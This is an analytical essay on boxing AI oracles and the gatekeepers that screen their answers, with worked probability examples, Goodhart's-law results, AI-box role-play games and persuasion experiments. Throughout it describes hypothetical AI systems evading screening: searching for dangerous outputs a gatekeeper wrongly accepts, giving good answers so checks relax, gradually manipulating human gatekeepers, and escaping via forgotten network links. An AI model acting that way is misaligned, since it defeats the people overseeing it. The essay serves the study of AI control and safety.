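# Gatekeepers and oracles for AI containment: why weak screening fails and what could be safer

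## Boxes, gatekeepers and oracles: the basic arrangement

AI containment, also called boxing or confinement, means running an AI system inside a "box", where it can affect the outside world only through one channel that people monitor. Most proposals confine an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. A gatekeeper, which may be a person or a program, inspects each answer and either releases or blocks it.

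Containment is for developers who have an AI that could do valuable work, such as producing a cure, a proof or an engineering plan, but who can't reliably find out what its goals are. If they could establish that the AI shared their aims, they would lose little by letting it act.

### One question from start to finish

Suppose a laboratory wants a small molecule that blocks a protein involved in some disease. A chemist types in the request and attaches what the laboratory knows about the protein. The AI works inside the box, with no network connection and no control over machinery, and writes a candidate answer consisting of a molecular structure and instructions for making it. Before the chemist sees the candidate, it goes to the gatekeeper, which applies an evaluation function, a rule that scores an output or simply accepts or rejects it. For a drug design, the rule might combine software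 that predicts toxicity with an expert's opinion of the instructions. If the candidate fails, the laboratory discards it and perhaps asks again. If it passes, it leaves the box, and people make the molecule, test it and eventually give it to patients.

All the physical work happens in that last step, and humans do it. In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) report the usual argument that oracles are safe because they can influence the world only through their users. They also raise the worry that an answer may be hard to verify and may serve a plan the user knows nothing about.

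### The case for oracles and the case against

The standard treatment is *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites it for the claim that oracles may be safer than other kinds of general AI. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026), cite it for the warning that isolation guarantees little if the AI's aims conflict with those of its users. These two readings are compatible, because an oracle can be safer than an AI that acts freely and still be dangerous.

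Armstrong's shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, explains why boxing an AI is worthwhile. A well-built box removes the many ways an AI with access to factories could physically escape. Developers can also add further controls to the box, such as resetting the AI after each run so that it can't pursue a plan across many conversations. They can ask questions that people could have solved themselves with enough time, and test a random sample of the answers, chosen after the AI has given them. Armstrong thinks a thousand exhaustive tests would give a good estimate of the oracle's trustworthiness, but that seems too generous. A thousand clean results put the rate of bad answers below roughly 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, but they are weak evidence that the AI isn't saving a single bad answer for the question that matters. The tests also leave out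 the most valuable questions, which are the ones that people could not have solved.

Armstrong's more interesting argument is about how much the designers have to specify. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to have their own values, but they could all agree on a safe oracle, which stays in the box and answers accurately. If the difficulty of a goal grows with the length of its shortest full description, a safe oracle should be far easier to build than a safe autonomous AI. But a full description of "stays in the box" is much longer than the English phrase. He notes that the rule must define the AI, including copies of its code, slightly altered copies and collections of small programs that jointly behave as it would. It must also define space and time in terms that the AI understands as its designers do. A safe oracle is probably still easier to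 specify, but by less than the short phrase suggests.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had attacked the idea before the 2012 paper, in his essay *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). He disputes the common claim among proponents that an oracle would need no goals because it would only answer questions. He argues that finding a good answer among all possible responses already takes a powerful search, which has to choose methods, gather information and perhaps improve its own code. Whether or not one calls this a goal, something in the system is strongly directing it towards a narrow set of results. He also objects that a solid box would not be enough because "human beings are not secure systems", so the people communicating with the AI would remain a weakness even if the box were perfect.

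Another proposal in the essay is to give the AI the goal of affecting the world only through its answers, with infinite negative utility for any other effect. But computation moves electrons, and a spinning hard drive exerts a tiny gravitational pull on everything around it. Every available action therefore scores minus infinity, so the goal cannot rank one action above another. Yudkowsky concedes that this is a silly version of the proposal, and a careful designer would avoid it.

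He also argues that an oracle able to answer any English question would have to be able to write the code of an AI that always does the right thing, so it would already contain a solution to the problem it was meant to avoid. This argument is much stronger against a universal oracle than against a laboratory that asks only for molecules. The argument about search applies to both. Yudkowsky does not rule out building an oracle, but he claims that getting one to behave as its designers imagine is a large alignment problem in its own right.

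### Four sets of outputs

Some notation makes it easier to say what a gatekeeper achieves. Let X be the set of all outputs that the AI could send through the channel. U is the set of useful outputs, those that would help with the question. D is the set of dangerous outputs, those that would lead to serious harm if they got out, including harm by way of the AI's own release. A is the set of outputs that the gatekeeper accepts. If the evaluation function f gives scores and the gatekeeper passes everything that scores at least t, then

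A = {x in X : f(x) ≥ t}.

An ideal gatekeeper accepts every safe, useful output and rejects every dangerous one. A real gatekeeper rejects some good drug designs, which costs the laboratory money and makes patients wait longer, and accepts some members of D. The dangerous outputs that can be falsely accepted form the intersection D∩A. Raising t shrinks D∩A, and rejecting everything empties it but makes the oracle useless.

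A gatekeeper is weak when D∩A is not empty and the AI can find a member of it. A password check also accepts a string that would let an intruder in, but it protects the account as long as the intruder can't find that string. Weakness therefore depends on the particular AI as well as the gatekeeper, so an evaluation function that was adequate for one model may, unchanged, be weak for its successor.

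*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes the simplest version of the problem. An oracle chooses one output from a list o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, e, where e is an output that eventually leads to its release. The paper assumes the worst case, in which the AI is arbitrarily intelligent and gets the highest possible reward by escaping, so it chooses e. This model has no gatekeeper, so every output gets through. Adding a gatekeeper helps exactly when it blocks e, and if there are many escape outputs, it has to block all of them.

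The sets U and D can overlap. Armstrong's shorter paper mentions technology with undetectable "poison pills", such as a device or drug that does what the users asked for but also does something they would never have accepted. Testing whether it does what they asked will not expose the other effect.

Useful and dangerous advice can also overlap because of who reads it, even when the AI is not at fault. Mattsson and colleagues model a defender and an attacker with strictly opposed interests who can both read an AI's advice. They prove that if the advice always lets the defender compute her best strategy, it also always lets the attacker compute his. The attacker can use the defender's best strategy to identify the best replies to it, and then only has to solve a set of linear equations. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, that is an easier kind of task than solving the game from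 scratch. The theorem assumes an attacker at least as capable as the defender, covers a broad class of games but not every conflict, and applies only when the AI gives the defender maximal help. In another of their examples, where only the AI knows certain facts, revealing some of them raises the defender's expected payoff from 1/2 to 3/4, while revealing all of them leaves it at 1/2. Still, it follows that for some advice, no evaluation function can separate useful from dangerous by the text alone, and the gatekeeper would have to know who will read it.

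### Three kinds of generator

How often an AI's outputs fall in D∩A depends on how the AI picks them. There are three cases to distinguish, and the drug request plays out differently in each.

An indifferent generator searches for a molecule that blocks the protein and has no preference about what happens afterwards. Its designs can still be dangerous, as any laboratory's can. For example, a compound might pass the early tests and damage the liver after two years. But nothing steers the designs towards the evaluator's blind spots, so a gatekeeper that is usually right will usually be enough. Narrow systems of this sort exist, and Sarma and Hay treat computer algebra software as a limited oracle. A more ambitious candidate is the "Scientist AI", which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 and Mattsson and colleagues describe as the prominent example. It combines a model of the world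 that generates theories to explain data with a component that answers questions. Whether a very capable system would stay indifferent is disputed, and Yudkowsky's point about search is the main reason for doubt.

A score-maximising generator picks the x for which f(x) is highest. Effects on patients influence its choice only if they change that score. Given the drug request, it may pick a molecule that the toxicity software rates as perfectly safe because the software has no data on that family of compounds. When the generator searches through many candidates, even rare evaluator errors become easy to hit.

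There is still a case for wanting this generator. The online essay *An AI-in-a-box success model* recommends "myopic" oracles, which care only about the reward for the current question. Such an AI has no reason to design a plan that looks good and secretly fails. The operators must then make a working answer the easiest way to get a high score. The essay advises them to ask for things they can test quickly and to give the reward only after the test. The laboratory would thus reward results in animals, not the software's prediction. The author admits that the scheme fails if operators reward attractive wishful thinking or take a large, irreversible step based on an untested plan. A reader commenting on the essay raises what may be a larger problem, which is that nobody yet knows how to verify that an AI is myopic.

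A generator with aims of its own ranks outputs by the effects they would have on the world. Let v(x) be the value to the AI of having x released. The gatekeeper then acts as a constraint, and the AI looks for the x in A with the highest v(x). If some member of D∩A serves the AI's aims better than any harmless answer, and the AI can find it, the AI will send it. For the drug request, this could be an effective medicine whose production depends on control software that the AI also wrote. It could also be an excellent, safe molecule, sent so that the laboratory relaxes its checks next time. The essay on AI in a box ranks this use of plausible plans to guide people as the worst risk it lists, ahead of persuasion and technical escape, and says that people raise it less often.

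The gatekeeper sees only the molecule, and all three generators might propose the same one, so inspecting a single output can't reveal which kind of system produced it. A laboratory that knew which kind it had would need the box much less. Anyone who claims that a screening method is safe has to say which generator it is safe against. Much of the disagreement about oracles arises because people have different kinds in mind.

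### Reading an answer, or only its verdict

In the drug example, an expert read the instructions before deciding whether to reject them. Rejection protects the patients but can't undo the text's effect on the expert, who might have read a promise, a threat or a convincing argument for bending the rules. For outputs that do harm by persuasion, a human gatekeeper in effect admits all of X.

A program can instead examine the candidate and report a single word, accept or reject. If it also destroys the rejected candidates, people outside learn only that they failed. This prevents persuasion only through rejected outputs, since people will still read whatever the program accepts. It also leaves the judgement entirely to the program, which can't be bribed but may miss something odd in a recipe that the expert would notice.

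### Walls and gate

Containment can fail at the walls or at the gate. The walls fail when influence gets out by a path that no gatekeeper watches. If the AI discovers a forgotten network link and uses it to send its molecule to a contract manufacturer, the quality of the evaluation function is irrelevant. The gate fails when the channel works as its builders intended but the gatekeeper approves a member of D. The laboratory then orders the molecule itself, through its normal procedures.

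Armstrong's physical precautions include a metal cage that blocks radio signals, no moving parts under the AI's control, a concrete bunker and explosives that a gatekeeper can set off. He prefers "dumb" precautions to clever ones because an AI might hack an advanced electronic lock but can't break through a wall without limbs. Leaks through computing hardware are harder to rule out than escapes through a door, and some designers would rather encrypt the whole computation. None of these measures secures the channel through which the AI communicates with people. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume perfect boxing at the outset, but their oracle still gets out, because an answer that people act on is itself an effect on the world. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* concludes that boxing may be hopeless against a highly intelligent system but still useful for constraining more limited ones.

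### Systems that work outside the box

These proposals are for an AI that sits apart from the world and sends out text. Companies deploy the leading models of 2026 quite differently. *GPT‑6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 product page for its flagship model, advertises computer use and browsing among the model's main strengths. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman told reporters that the model can fill out forms and navigate across web pages. A commenter under Yudkowsky's 2008 essay had given the commercial reason for this, arguing that an AI that only advises is slow because it keeps humans in the loop, and that somebody with a faster system will overtake its owners.

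Isolation has partly returned for models in training. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported in October that, after a series of incidents, the company would stop giving frontier models internet access during training. This leaves open what stands between a model and the network once customers use it. When a deployed agent submits a form, its output is already an action, so there is no separate step in which someone decides whether to act on it, as a chemist would look at a molecule and decide whether to make it. A gatekeeper for such an agent has to judge long sequences of clicks and commands, many of them harmless individually, before each one takes effect.

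## How selection exploits an evaluator's errors

A gatekeeper that judges almost all randomly drawn outputs correctly can still pass a dangerous one almost every time an AI searches for one, because the search does not return a fair sample of the outputs the gatekeeper accepts. The argument differs between an AI with its own aims and an AI that only maximises its score. The danger is much greater in the first case than in the simplest version of the second.

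### Searching for a dangerous output

Let g = 10⁻³ be the share of all possible outputs that are good and that the gatekeeper accepts. Let b = 10⁻⁹ be the share that are dangerous and accepted, the set D∩A. Assume that the gatekeeper accepts nothing else. An accepted output picked at random is then dangerous with probability b/(g + b), or about one in a million, so a laboratory that tested its gatekeeper this way would be very satisfied with it.

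Now suppose the AI considers N candidates, drawn independently, inside its own reasoning, where nobody sees them. If it prefers any member of D∩A to every harmless answer, it will send a dangerous output whenever it has found at least one, and the probability of that is

1 − (1 − b)^N.

With N = 10¹⁰, the AI finds ten such outputs on average and has about a 99.995 per cent chance of finding at least one, even though the gatekeeper makes the same mistakes as before.

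| Candidates searched | Selection in bits | Chance of a dangerous output, b = 10⁻⁹ | Same, with a gate 1,000 times stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 10 | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% |
| 10⁶ | 20 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 10⁹ | 30 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 10¹⁰ | 33 | 99.995% | 1% |
| 10¹³ | 43 | nearly 100% | 99.995% |

The bits in the table measure selection pressure, or how strongly a search narrows the possibilities. Yudkowsky proposed this measure in his essay *Measuring Optimization Power*. To calculate it, one divides the number of all outcomes by the number that are at least as good as the one achieved, then takes the base-2 logarithm. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, reaching the second-best of eight outcomes takes 2 bits. Finding one output in a billion takes about 30 bits and finding one in a trillion takes about 40, so passing a gate that is a thousand times stricter takes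 only about ten more bits.

How much protection ten bits provides depends on how the AI searches. If it draws candidates at random and checks them, it has to examine a thousand times as many, which is protection any laboratory should welcome. But capable systems don't compose text by shuffling letters. Yudkowsky points out that matching a Shakespeare play by randomly reordering a book's letters would take far more than a trillion attempts, and yet people write plays. Choosing one word from a list of a thousand also amounts to ten bits, so an AI that understands what the gatekeeper looks for may get through the stricter gate with slightly more careful wording.

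Readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected that the measure ignores the number of trials, and one later suggested separating "power" from "effort". The objection is fair, and it applies to the weakest part of the argument. Bits measure how rare an output is, which is only loosely related to how hard a particular AI must work to find it.

The calculation also leaves out a risk to the AI, which must predict the gatekeeper's verdict before it sends anything. If its predictions are right nine times in ten, one attempt in ten shows a rejected dangerous output to people who may then switch the AI off. But the table favors the stricter gate by assuming that it still accepts as many good outputs as before, when a real one would reject more of them.

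### The best score out of a thousand

For an AI that only maximises its score, write the score as

score = value + error,

where value is what the laboratory would think of the output if it knew everything about it, and error is whatever the evaluator adds or subtracts by mistake. Let both be normally distributed around zero and independent of each other, with a standard deviation of 1 for value and 2 for error. This is a poor evaluator but not a useless one, since its scores have a correlation of about 0.45 with value.

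The variances sum to 1 + 4 = 5, so the scores have a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning output has an expected score of about 7.25. Value accounts for one fifth of the variance, so on average it accounts for one fifth of a given score. The winner's expected value is therefore about 1.45, and the other 5.80 is error. A perfect evaluator would pick an output with an expected value of 3.24 from the same 1,000 candidates.

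Searching a million candidates raises the expected score to about 10.87 and the expected value to 2.17. With a perfect evaluator, the expected value would be 4.86. The extra ten bits of selection add 0.72 units of value and 2.90 units of error.

This is disappointing for the laboratory, but it isn't dangerous. Suppose an output does serious harm if its value is below −2. A random candidate is that bad about 2.3 per cent of the time, and the winner out of a thousand is that bad less than 0.01 per cent of the time. Selection by a mediocre evaluator has made the answer safer, so hard optimisation of a flawed measure doesn't always end badly.

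The laboratory can also correct its expectations by dividing each score by five. If the evaluator is equally unreliable about every candidate, this doesn't change which molecule ranks first. Correcting the scores helps the laboratory choose when reliability varies between candidates. Suppose the toxicity software's errors have a standard deviation of 2 on an unfamiliar family of compounds and 0.5 on a familiar one. A score of 7 for an unfamiliar compound then implies an expected value of 1.4, while a score of 3 for a familiar one implies 2.4, so the laboratory should prefer the compound with the lower score. But the laboratory needs to know how large the errors are for each family, and a wide search will also turn up families for which it has misjudged their size.

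### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, who said in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind it, which Manheim and Garrabrant had distinguished in 2018.

The calculation with normal errors is an example of regressional Goodhart, in which selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for noise. A basketball team that recruits on height alone, for example, gets players who are worse than their height suggests. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form of Goodhart to beat, because a Bayesian correction like the one above accounts for the noise.

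Extremal Goodhart occurs when the search leaves the range in which the measure and the goal were related. Toxicity software fitted to ordinary small molecules may be accurate on all of them but give a meaningless result for the bizarre structure that gets the top score. The loss of accuracy can be abrupt, which makes it harder to anticipate.

In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated only because something else causes both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of long answers, which may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

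Adversarial Goodhart occurs in the billion-to-one search, where an AI works against the measure for its own purposes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, an experimental study of learned evaluators, warns that its results may not apply to this case because its models were too weak to attempt such strategies.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The reassuring result for normal errors depends on how quickly a normal distribution falls off. The online essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic* notes that, among outcomes at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1 per cent reach five. Very large errors and very large values are both so rare that an extreme score most likely comes from a fairly large error combined with a fairly large value.

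A distribution is heavy-tailed if it falls off more slowly than any exponential. Each additional unit of error then takes less selection to reach than the last, and an extreme score usually comes from one enormous term. Toxicity software would have heavy-tailed errors if it were slightly off for most molecules but returned an absurdly high safety score for a few odd ones that triggered a numerical fault. In the essay's illustration, value and error have the same heavy-tailed distribution, and the top outputs are equally likely to be nearly all value or nearly all error. If the same amount of selection can raise error twice as far as value, then in the limit all of the selection goes into raising error.

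The essay and its sequels became a paper. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that as the required score rises without limit, the expected value of the outputs that reach it falls back to the average over all outputs. Screening then achieves nothing. Their theorem has these conditions:

- Value and error are independent, and value has a finite mean.
- Error is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. For a very high x, the sum of two errors exceeds x about twice as often as one error does, because one of the two is nearly always responsible.
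- High values are much rarer than high errors. The probability that value exceeds t, divided by the probability that error exceeds t, must go to zero even after multiplication by tᵖ, for some p greater than 1.

They also prove a converse. Suppose error is independent of value, and value has a finite mean and no upper limit. If the error's tail falls off fast enough, as it does for normal errors, then expected value grows without bound as the required score rises.

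One reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objected that "catastrophic" is the wrong word for an outcome no worse than not optimising at all. The reply was that the term echoes "catastrophic forgetting" in machine learning, where a model loses a skill completely. It added that with a very capable system, the unoptimised starting point could itself be a disaster. This reply is fairly persuasive for a boxed AI, because without effective screening, people would be accepting answers from a system that nobody trusts.

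A laboratory needs to know when to stop selecting, and a limit theorem does not provide that point. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses a model with a bounded goal and errors that follow a power law. As selection increases, the expected goal first rises and then drops sharply to where it started. The paper suggests a rough limit on selectivity that depends on the original correlation between score and goal. With a correlation of 0.9, it can be counterproductive to select more narrowly than the top 49 per cent, which is about one bit of selection. Choosing the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures do not hold in general. In another of the paper's examples, where the goal also follows a power law, the harm begins only after about 22 bits.

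### Limits on average selection

The main theorem of Kwa and colleagues concerns a common safeguard in training. Developers train a model to get higher scores from a learned evaluator but penalise it for moving away from the model they started with. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution P and an original distribution Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x)/Q(x)).

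With logarithms to base 2, the KL divergence is the average number of bits by which the new model favours its own outputs, relative to the original model. By the theorem, if the original model's scores are heavy-tailed, a new distribution can have an average score as high as one likes while its KL divergence from the original is as small as one likes.

For example, suppose an output from the original model scores above x with probability x⁻³, for x of at least 1. Scores above a million then have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A new model raises that probability to one in 10,000 and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by about 150, while its KL divergence from the original is less than a two-hundredth of a bit. About one output in 10,000 carries roughly 46 bits of selection, and the rest carry almost none. KL divergence averages over all outputs, so it conceals the rare one that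 a gatekeeper has to worry about.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a better penalty in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They replace KL with Rényi divergence, which averages a power of the ratio P(x)/Q(x) before taking the logarithm, so rare but extreme ratios count for far more. In the numerical example, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 33 bits, so a limit of a few bits would rule out the new model. They also prove that limiting Rényi divergence caps the rise in the average score for a broad family of distributions, including many heavy-tailed ones, but not power laws like the one in this example.

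Zhang and colleagues also study drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. In their family of distributions, the expected score rises no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ), where θ is 2 for normal-like tails, 1 for exponential tails and less than 1 for heavy tails. Doubling the bits of selection multiplies this bound by about 1.4 when θ is 2 and by 4 when θ is one half. These bounds limit only the score, and an output with a modest score can still be bad.

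In a comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, Kwa describes a result by Cassidy Laidlaw that bounds a more relevant quantity, the gap between score and true value. The bound assumes a minimum correlation between the two and a limit on the chi-squared divergence between the new model and the old one, a measure closely related to Rényi divergence of order 2. Kwa considers the result restrictive in practice because the new model can't be vastly more likely than the old one to reach any given state, so the old one must already be capable. All these limits also require that developers control the probability distribution of the AI's outputs and have reason to trust the starting model.

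### Errors that depend on the output

Most of these results assume that the evaluator's error is independent of the output's quality. Kwa and colleagues say that real evaluators seem to violate this assumption. The two learned evaluators they tested looked light-tailed, and they suspect that such evaluators still fail under optimisation because their errors depend on the output's quality.

In their example, value and error have the same standard deviations as in the calculation above, 1 and 2, but the evaluator makes errors only when value lies between −1 and 1. This evaluator is better than the earlier one because it makes no mistakes about very good or very bad outputs. Yet as the required score rises, the expected value of what it selects goes to zero. The highest scores now go to mediocre outputs with large errors in their favour, while excellent outputs get only the scores they deserve.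 In the original calculation, the evaluator overrated excellent outputs as often as mediocre ones, so excellent outputs could also get the highest scores. The good result for normal errors therefore depended partly on the evaluator being wrong about the best candidates too.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the independence assumption for the normal case. They prove that expected value keeps growing with the required score, whatever the correlation between value and error, provided value varies more than error. The worked example does not meet this condition. If its value and error had a correlation of −0.75, so that the evaluator tended to overrate bad outputs, the highest-scoring of a thousand outputs would have an expected score of about 4.58 and an expected value of about −1.15, which is worse than a random pick. A laboratory would probably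 notice such an evaluator, because ordinary testing would show that higher scores tend to go with lower value.

Failures confined to the extremes are harder to catch. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, so routine checks of the mean and variance reveal no problem. Only the thickness of the error's tail varies, and the tail is thickest for the worst outputs. As selection increases, the expected value of the goal goes to minus infinity.

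This is the closest that the score-maximising argument comes to real danger, and it fits manipulation better than independent noise does. Another commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* compares it to an expert reading a research proposal. The expert's opinion is normally sound, but it becomes completely unreliable if the proposal contains manipulation beyond human skill. The expert is then most wrong about the texts that would do the most harm, so a search for the expert's approval leads to those texts even if the AI is indifferent to the harm.

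The search may also happen during training, before anyone asks the model a question. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies the same analysis to training, where the candidates are settings of a model's parameters. If a laboratory rewards a model whenever the gatekeeper accepts its answers, training selects for models whose answers are accepted, and some of those models will succeed by exploiting the gatekeeper's errors.

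### Where the argument fails

If D∩A is empty, the search can be arbitrarily powerful. *When Can Optimization Be Done Safely?* (StrivingForLegibility, 2023) gives the example of fitting a straight line to data. No line is dangerous, so any amount of searching for the best one is safe. A search over neural networks doesn't have this guarantee, because they can implement arbitrary programs, including dangerous ones.

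Many tasks lie somewhere between those two, and a developer can shrink the set of candidates before the search starts. *Safety Data Sheets for Optimization Processes* recommends a list of candidates known to be safe over a list of forbidden ones, because leaving a useful candidate off the safe list only loses that answer, while leaving a member of D∩A off the forbidden list lets the search find it. In the drug example, the AI could choose only among compounds that doctors already prescribe for other diseases, which would prevent it from proposing an unknown poison but also from discovering a new molecule.

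The argument also fails when the search is weak. With a million candidates and b = 10⁻⁹, the chance of a dangerous output is one in a thousand, which many laboratories would accept for an ordinary question. It is hard to know that a search is weak, however, because operators can count the candidates that a simple program tries but not those that a reasoning model considers and drops. They can make the model's search less efficient by keeping the evaluation function secret and not letting the model learn from repeated verdicts.

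Finally, the generator may have no preference among accepted outputs. It then sends a dangerous one about once in a million times, as a random pick would. Designs that choose at random among acceptable answers are meant to produce this behavior. But the one-in-a-million figure holds for one particular threshold. Kwa and colleagues note that their theorem about a rising required score could describe an AI that takes a random acceptable action. If errors are heavy-tailed and the threshold is very high, a random accepted output is no better on average than an unscreened one, so raising the threshold can make this kind of gatekeeper worse.

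### Turner's objection

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that the whole problem comes from a bad design choice, which is to build a system where one part's only goal is to propose plans that another part will rate highly. He compares two children. One wants to work hard and behave well, and the other wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well. They act alike while they are young. As the second child gets cleverer, he notices that his mother gives undeserved credit for time spent near a teacher she likes, and eventually he finds things to do or say that earn an absurdly high rating and have nothing to do with school. The first child has no reason to look for such things.

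Turner also points out that simple goals don't help. A grader for making diamonds or petting dogs could be exploited just as a grader for human values could, so he thinks the difficulty lies in the design and has little to do with the goals. He is about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against a proposer as intelligent as the one it has to face. He thinks the common-sense view that judging a plan is easier than inventing one fails when the inventor knows how the judge works and is trying to deceive it. He advises building AIs that care about the goal itself instead of trying to perfect the grader.

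This advice is practical for a laboratory building a score-maximiser. The laboratory can choose to keep the best of a thousand answers, the best of a million, or neither. A gatekeeper facing an untrusted AI, however, has no say in how the AI searches. The developers may have tried to produce the first child, but they use a box because they can't tell whether they succeeded. They may instead have produced an AI that doesn't care about grades and has values that conflict with theirs. Turner's criticism of grader-optimisers doesn't apply to that AI, but the first calculation does.

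## Human gatekeepers

A toxicity program gives the same molecule the same score every time. Its blind spots may be large, but the molecules it examines can't change them. Reading a page of argument for a molecule, however, slightly changes how a chemist evaluates later outputs. She may have learned some chemistry, come to like the system, or begun to doubt one of the laboratory's rules. If h is everything she has read from the AI, her evaluation function is f(x; h), and every output she reads adds to h, including the ones she rejects. An AI with aims of its own could use its first hundred outputs to give harmless answers that make her easier to satisfy, enlarging the set A before it sends anything from D.

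This also makes a human gatekeeper hard to test. A laboratory can run a program against thousands of dangerous examples and then reset it. But it can't find out whether a person can withstand manipulation by a particular AI without letting the AI try to manipulate her.

The same problem comes up in the search for extraterrestrial signals. *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018) describes a hypothetical case in which researchers run an AI contained in a long message on an isolated computer on the moon. The paper argues that even in a military-style experiment, the staff would go home after work with their own feelings about what they had read. It also calls well-designed boxes useless, but this argument doesn't support that claim, because people who could be swayed by a text often won't be.

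Human gatekeepers can fail in three ways. The AI may persuade them to relax its confinement. They may approve a flawed answer because they cannot check it. Or they may tire after hundreds of approvals and stop reading carefully.

### The AI-box role-plays

The usual evidence that a person might let an AI out is a game that Yudkowsky devised in 2002 for people who said they could always say no. One player acts as the AI and the other as the gatekeeper, and they type to each other in a private channel for at least two hours. The gatekeeper must keep talking but may resist by any means, including bad logic, stepping out of character or flat refusal. The AI player may not offer or threaten anything outside the game, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out. The AI player also decides the results of any test the gatekeeper runs in the game, so a promised cancer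 cure works if the AI player says it does. Neither player may reveal more than the outcome unless both agree.

Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean that July. He would have owed Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they had kept him in the box, but both released him. People then began to offer him stakes in the thousands of dollars, and he played three more games, winning the first and losing the other two, for a total of three releases in five games. He has published no transcripts.

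Other players have had mixed results too. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, Tuxedage reports two wins, one as the gatekeeper and one as the AI. Tuxedage later accepted the two highest bids from many challengers and lost both games as the AI. One of these games would have paid $750 for a win and lasted two and a half hours, with about 13,000 words exchanged. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* reports a gatekeeper's loss in another game.

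Yudkowsky's five gatekeepers were far from a random sample. He played at first only with people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine an AI persuading them, and later with people who offered money. Even in a random sample of five, three releases would be compatible with a true release rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They do count against the claim that nobody who had resolved to refuse could be talked round, since one honest counterexample is enough for that, but they can't be used to estimate how often a laboratory's own staff would give in.

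The low stakes may have affected the results. The gatekeeper who lost the third game wrote afterwards that he hadn't cared about the money, had been curious about the methods, and still favoured boxing. Releasing a pretend AI harms nobody, so a player may do it because the story has become interesting. On the other hand, the AI player has only human abilities and can't hand over a real cure.

Secrecy in the game is meant to stop critics from reading the winning argument and deciding that it wouldn't have worked on them. It also prevents outsiders from checking how hard the gatekeepers tried. A commenter in the online discussion *AI box* suggests that secrecy also helps the AI player, because gatekeepers will reply differently if they expect the public to read what they write. A laboratory could therefore tell its gatekeepers that colleagues will review every conversation, though those colleagues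 would then be exposed to the AI's words too.

The game does not count the failure that matters most to a laboratory that only wants molecules from its AI. Under the rules, a gatekeeper can accept the blueprint for a device that would obviously free the AI and still not lose.

### Persuasion in controlled experiments

There is now much better evidence on whether AI can persuade people at all. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation had six turns and took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an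 AI about something non-political.

The table shows how much each group of human persuaders shifted opinion on average, relative to the control group, and how much more the AI systems shifted it. Both figures are in points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift achieved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
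| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with the AI to practise on | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Everyone except the random workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders exceeded the average for the AI systems. The coached debaters' figure comes from a comparison within one study. Uncoached debaters had trailed by 6.0 points on that comparison, so coaching narrowed the gap by about a third.

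The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Whether participants felt that their partner had made things up had almost no relation to how many of the partner's claims were false.

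A laboratory could impose the same limits on a boxed AI, and shorter answers have other advantages. But a slowed AI that matches champion debaters can still persuade people.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

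These effects fade. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on a new donation was undetectable after four and a half months. Fading helps a gatekeeper only if it happens before anyone acts on the approval, and the follow-up doesn't show how much of the effect remains after a week.

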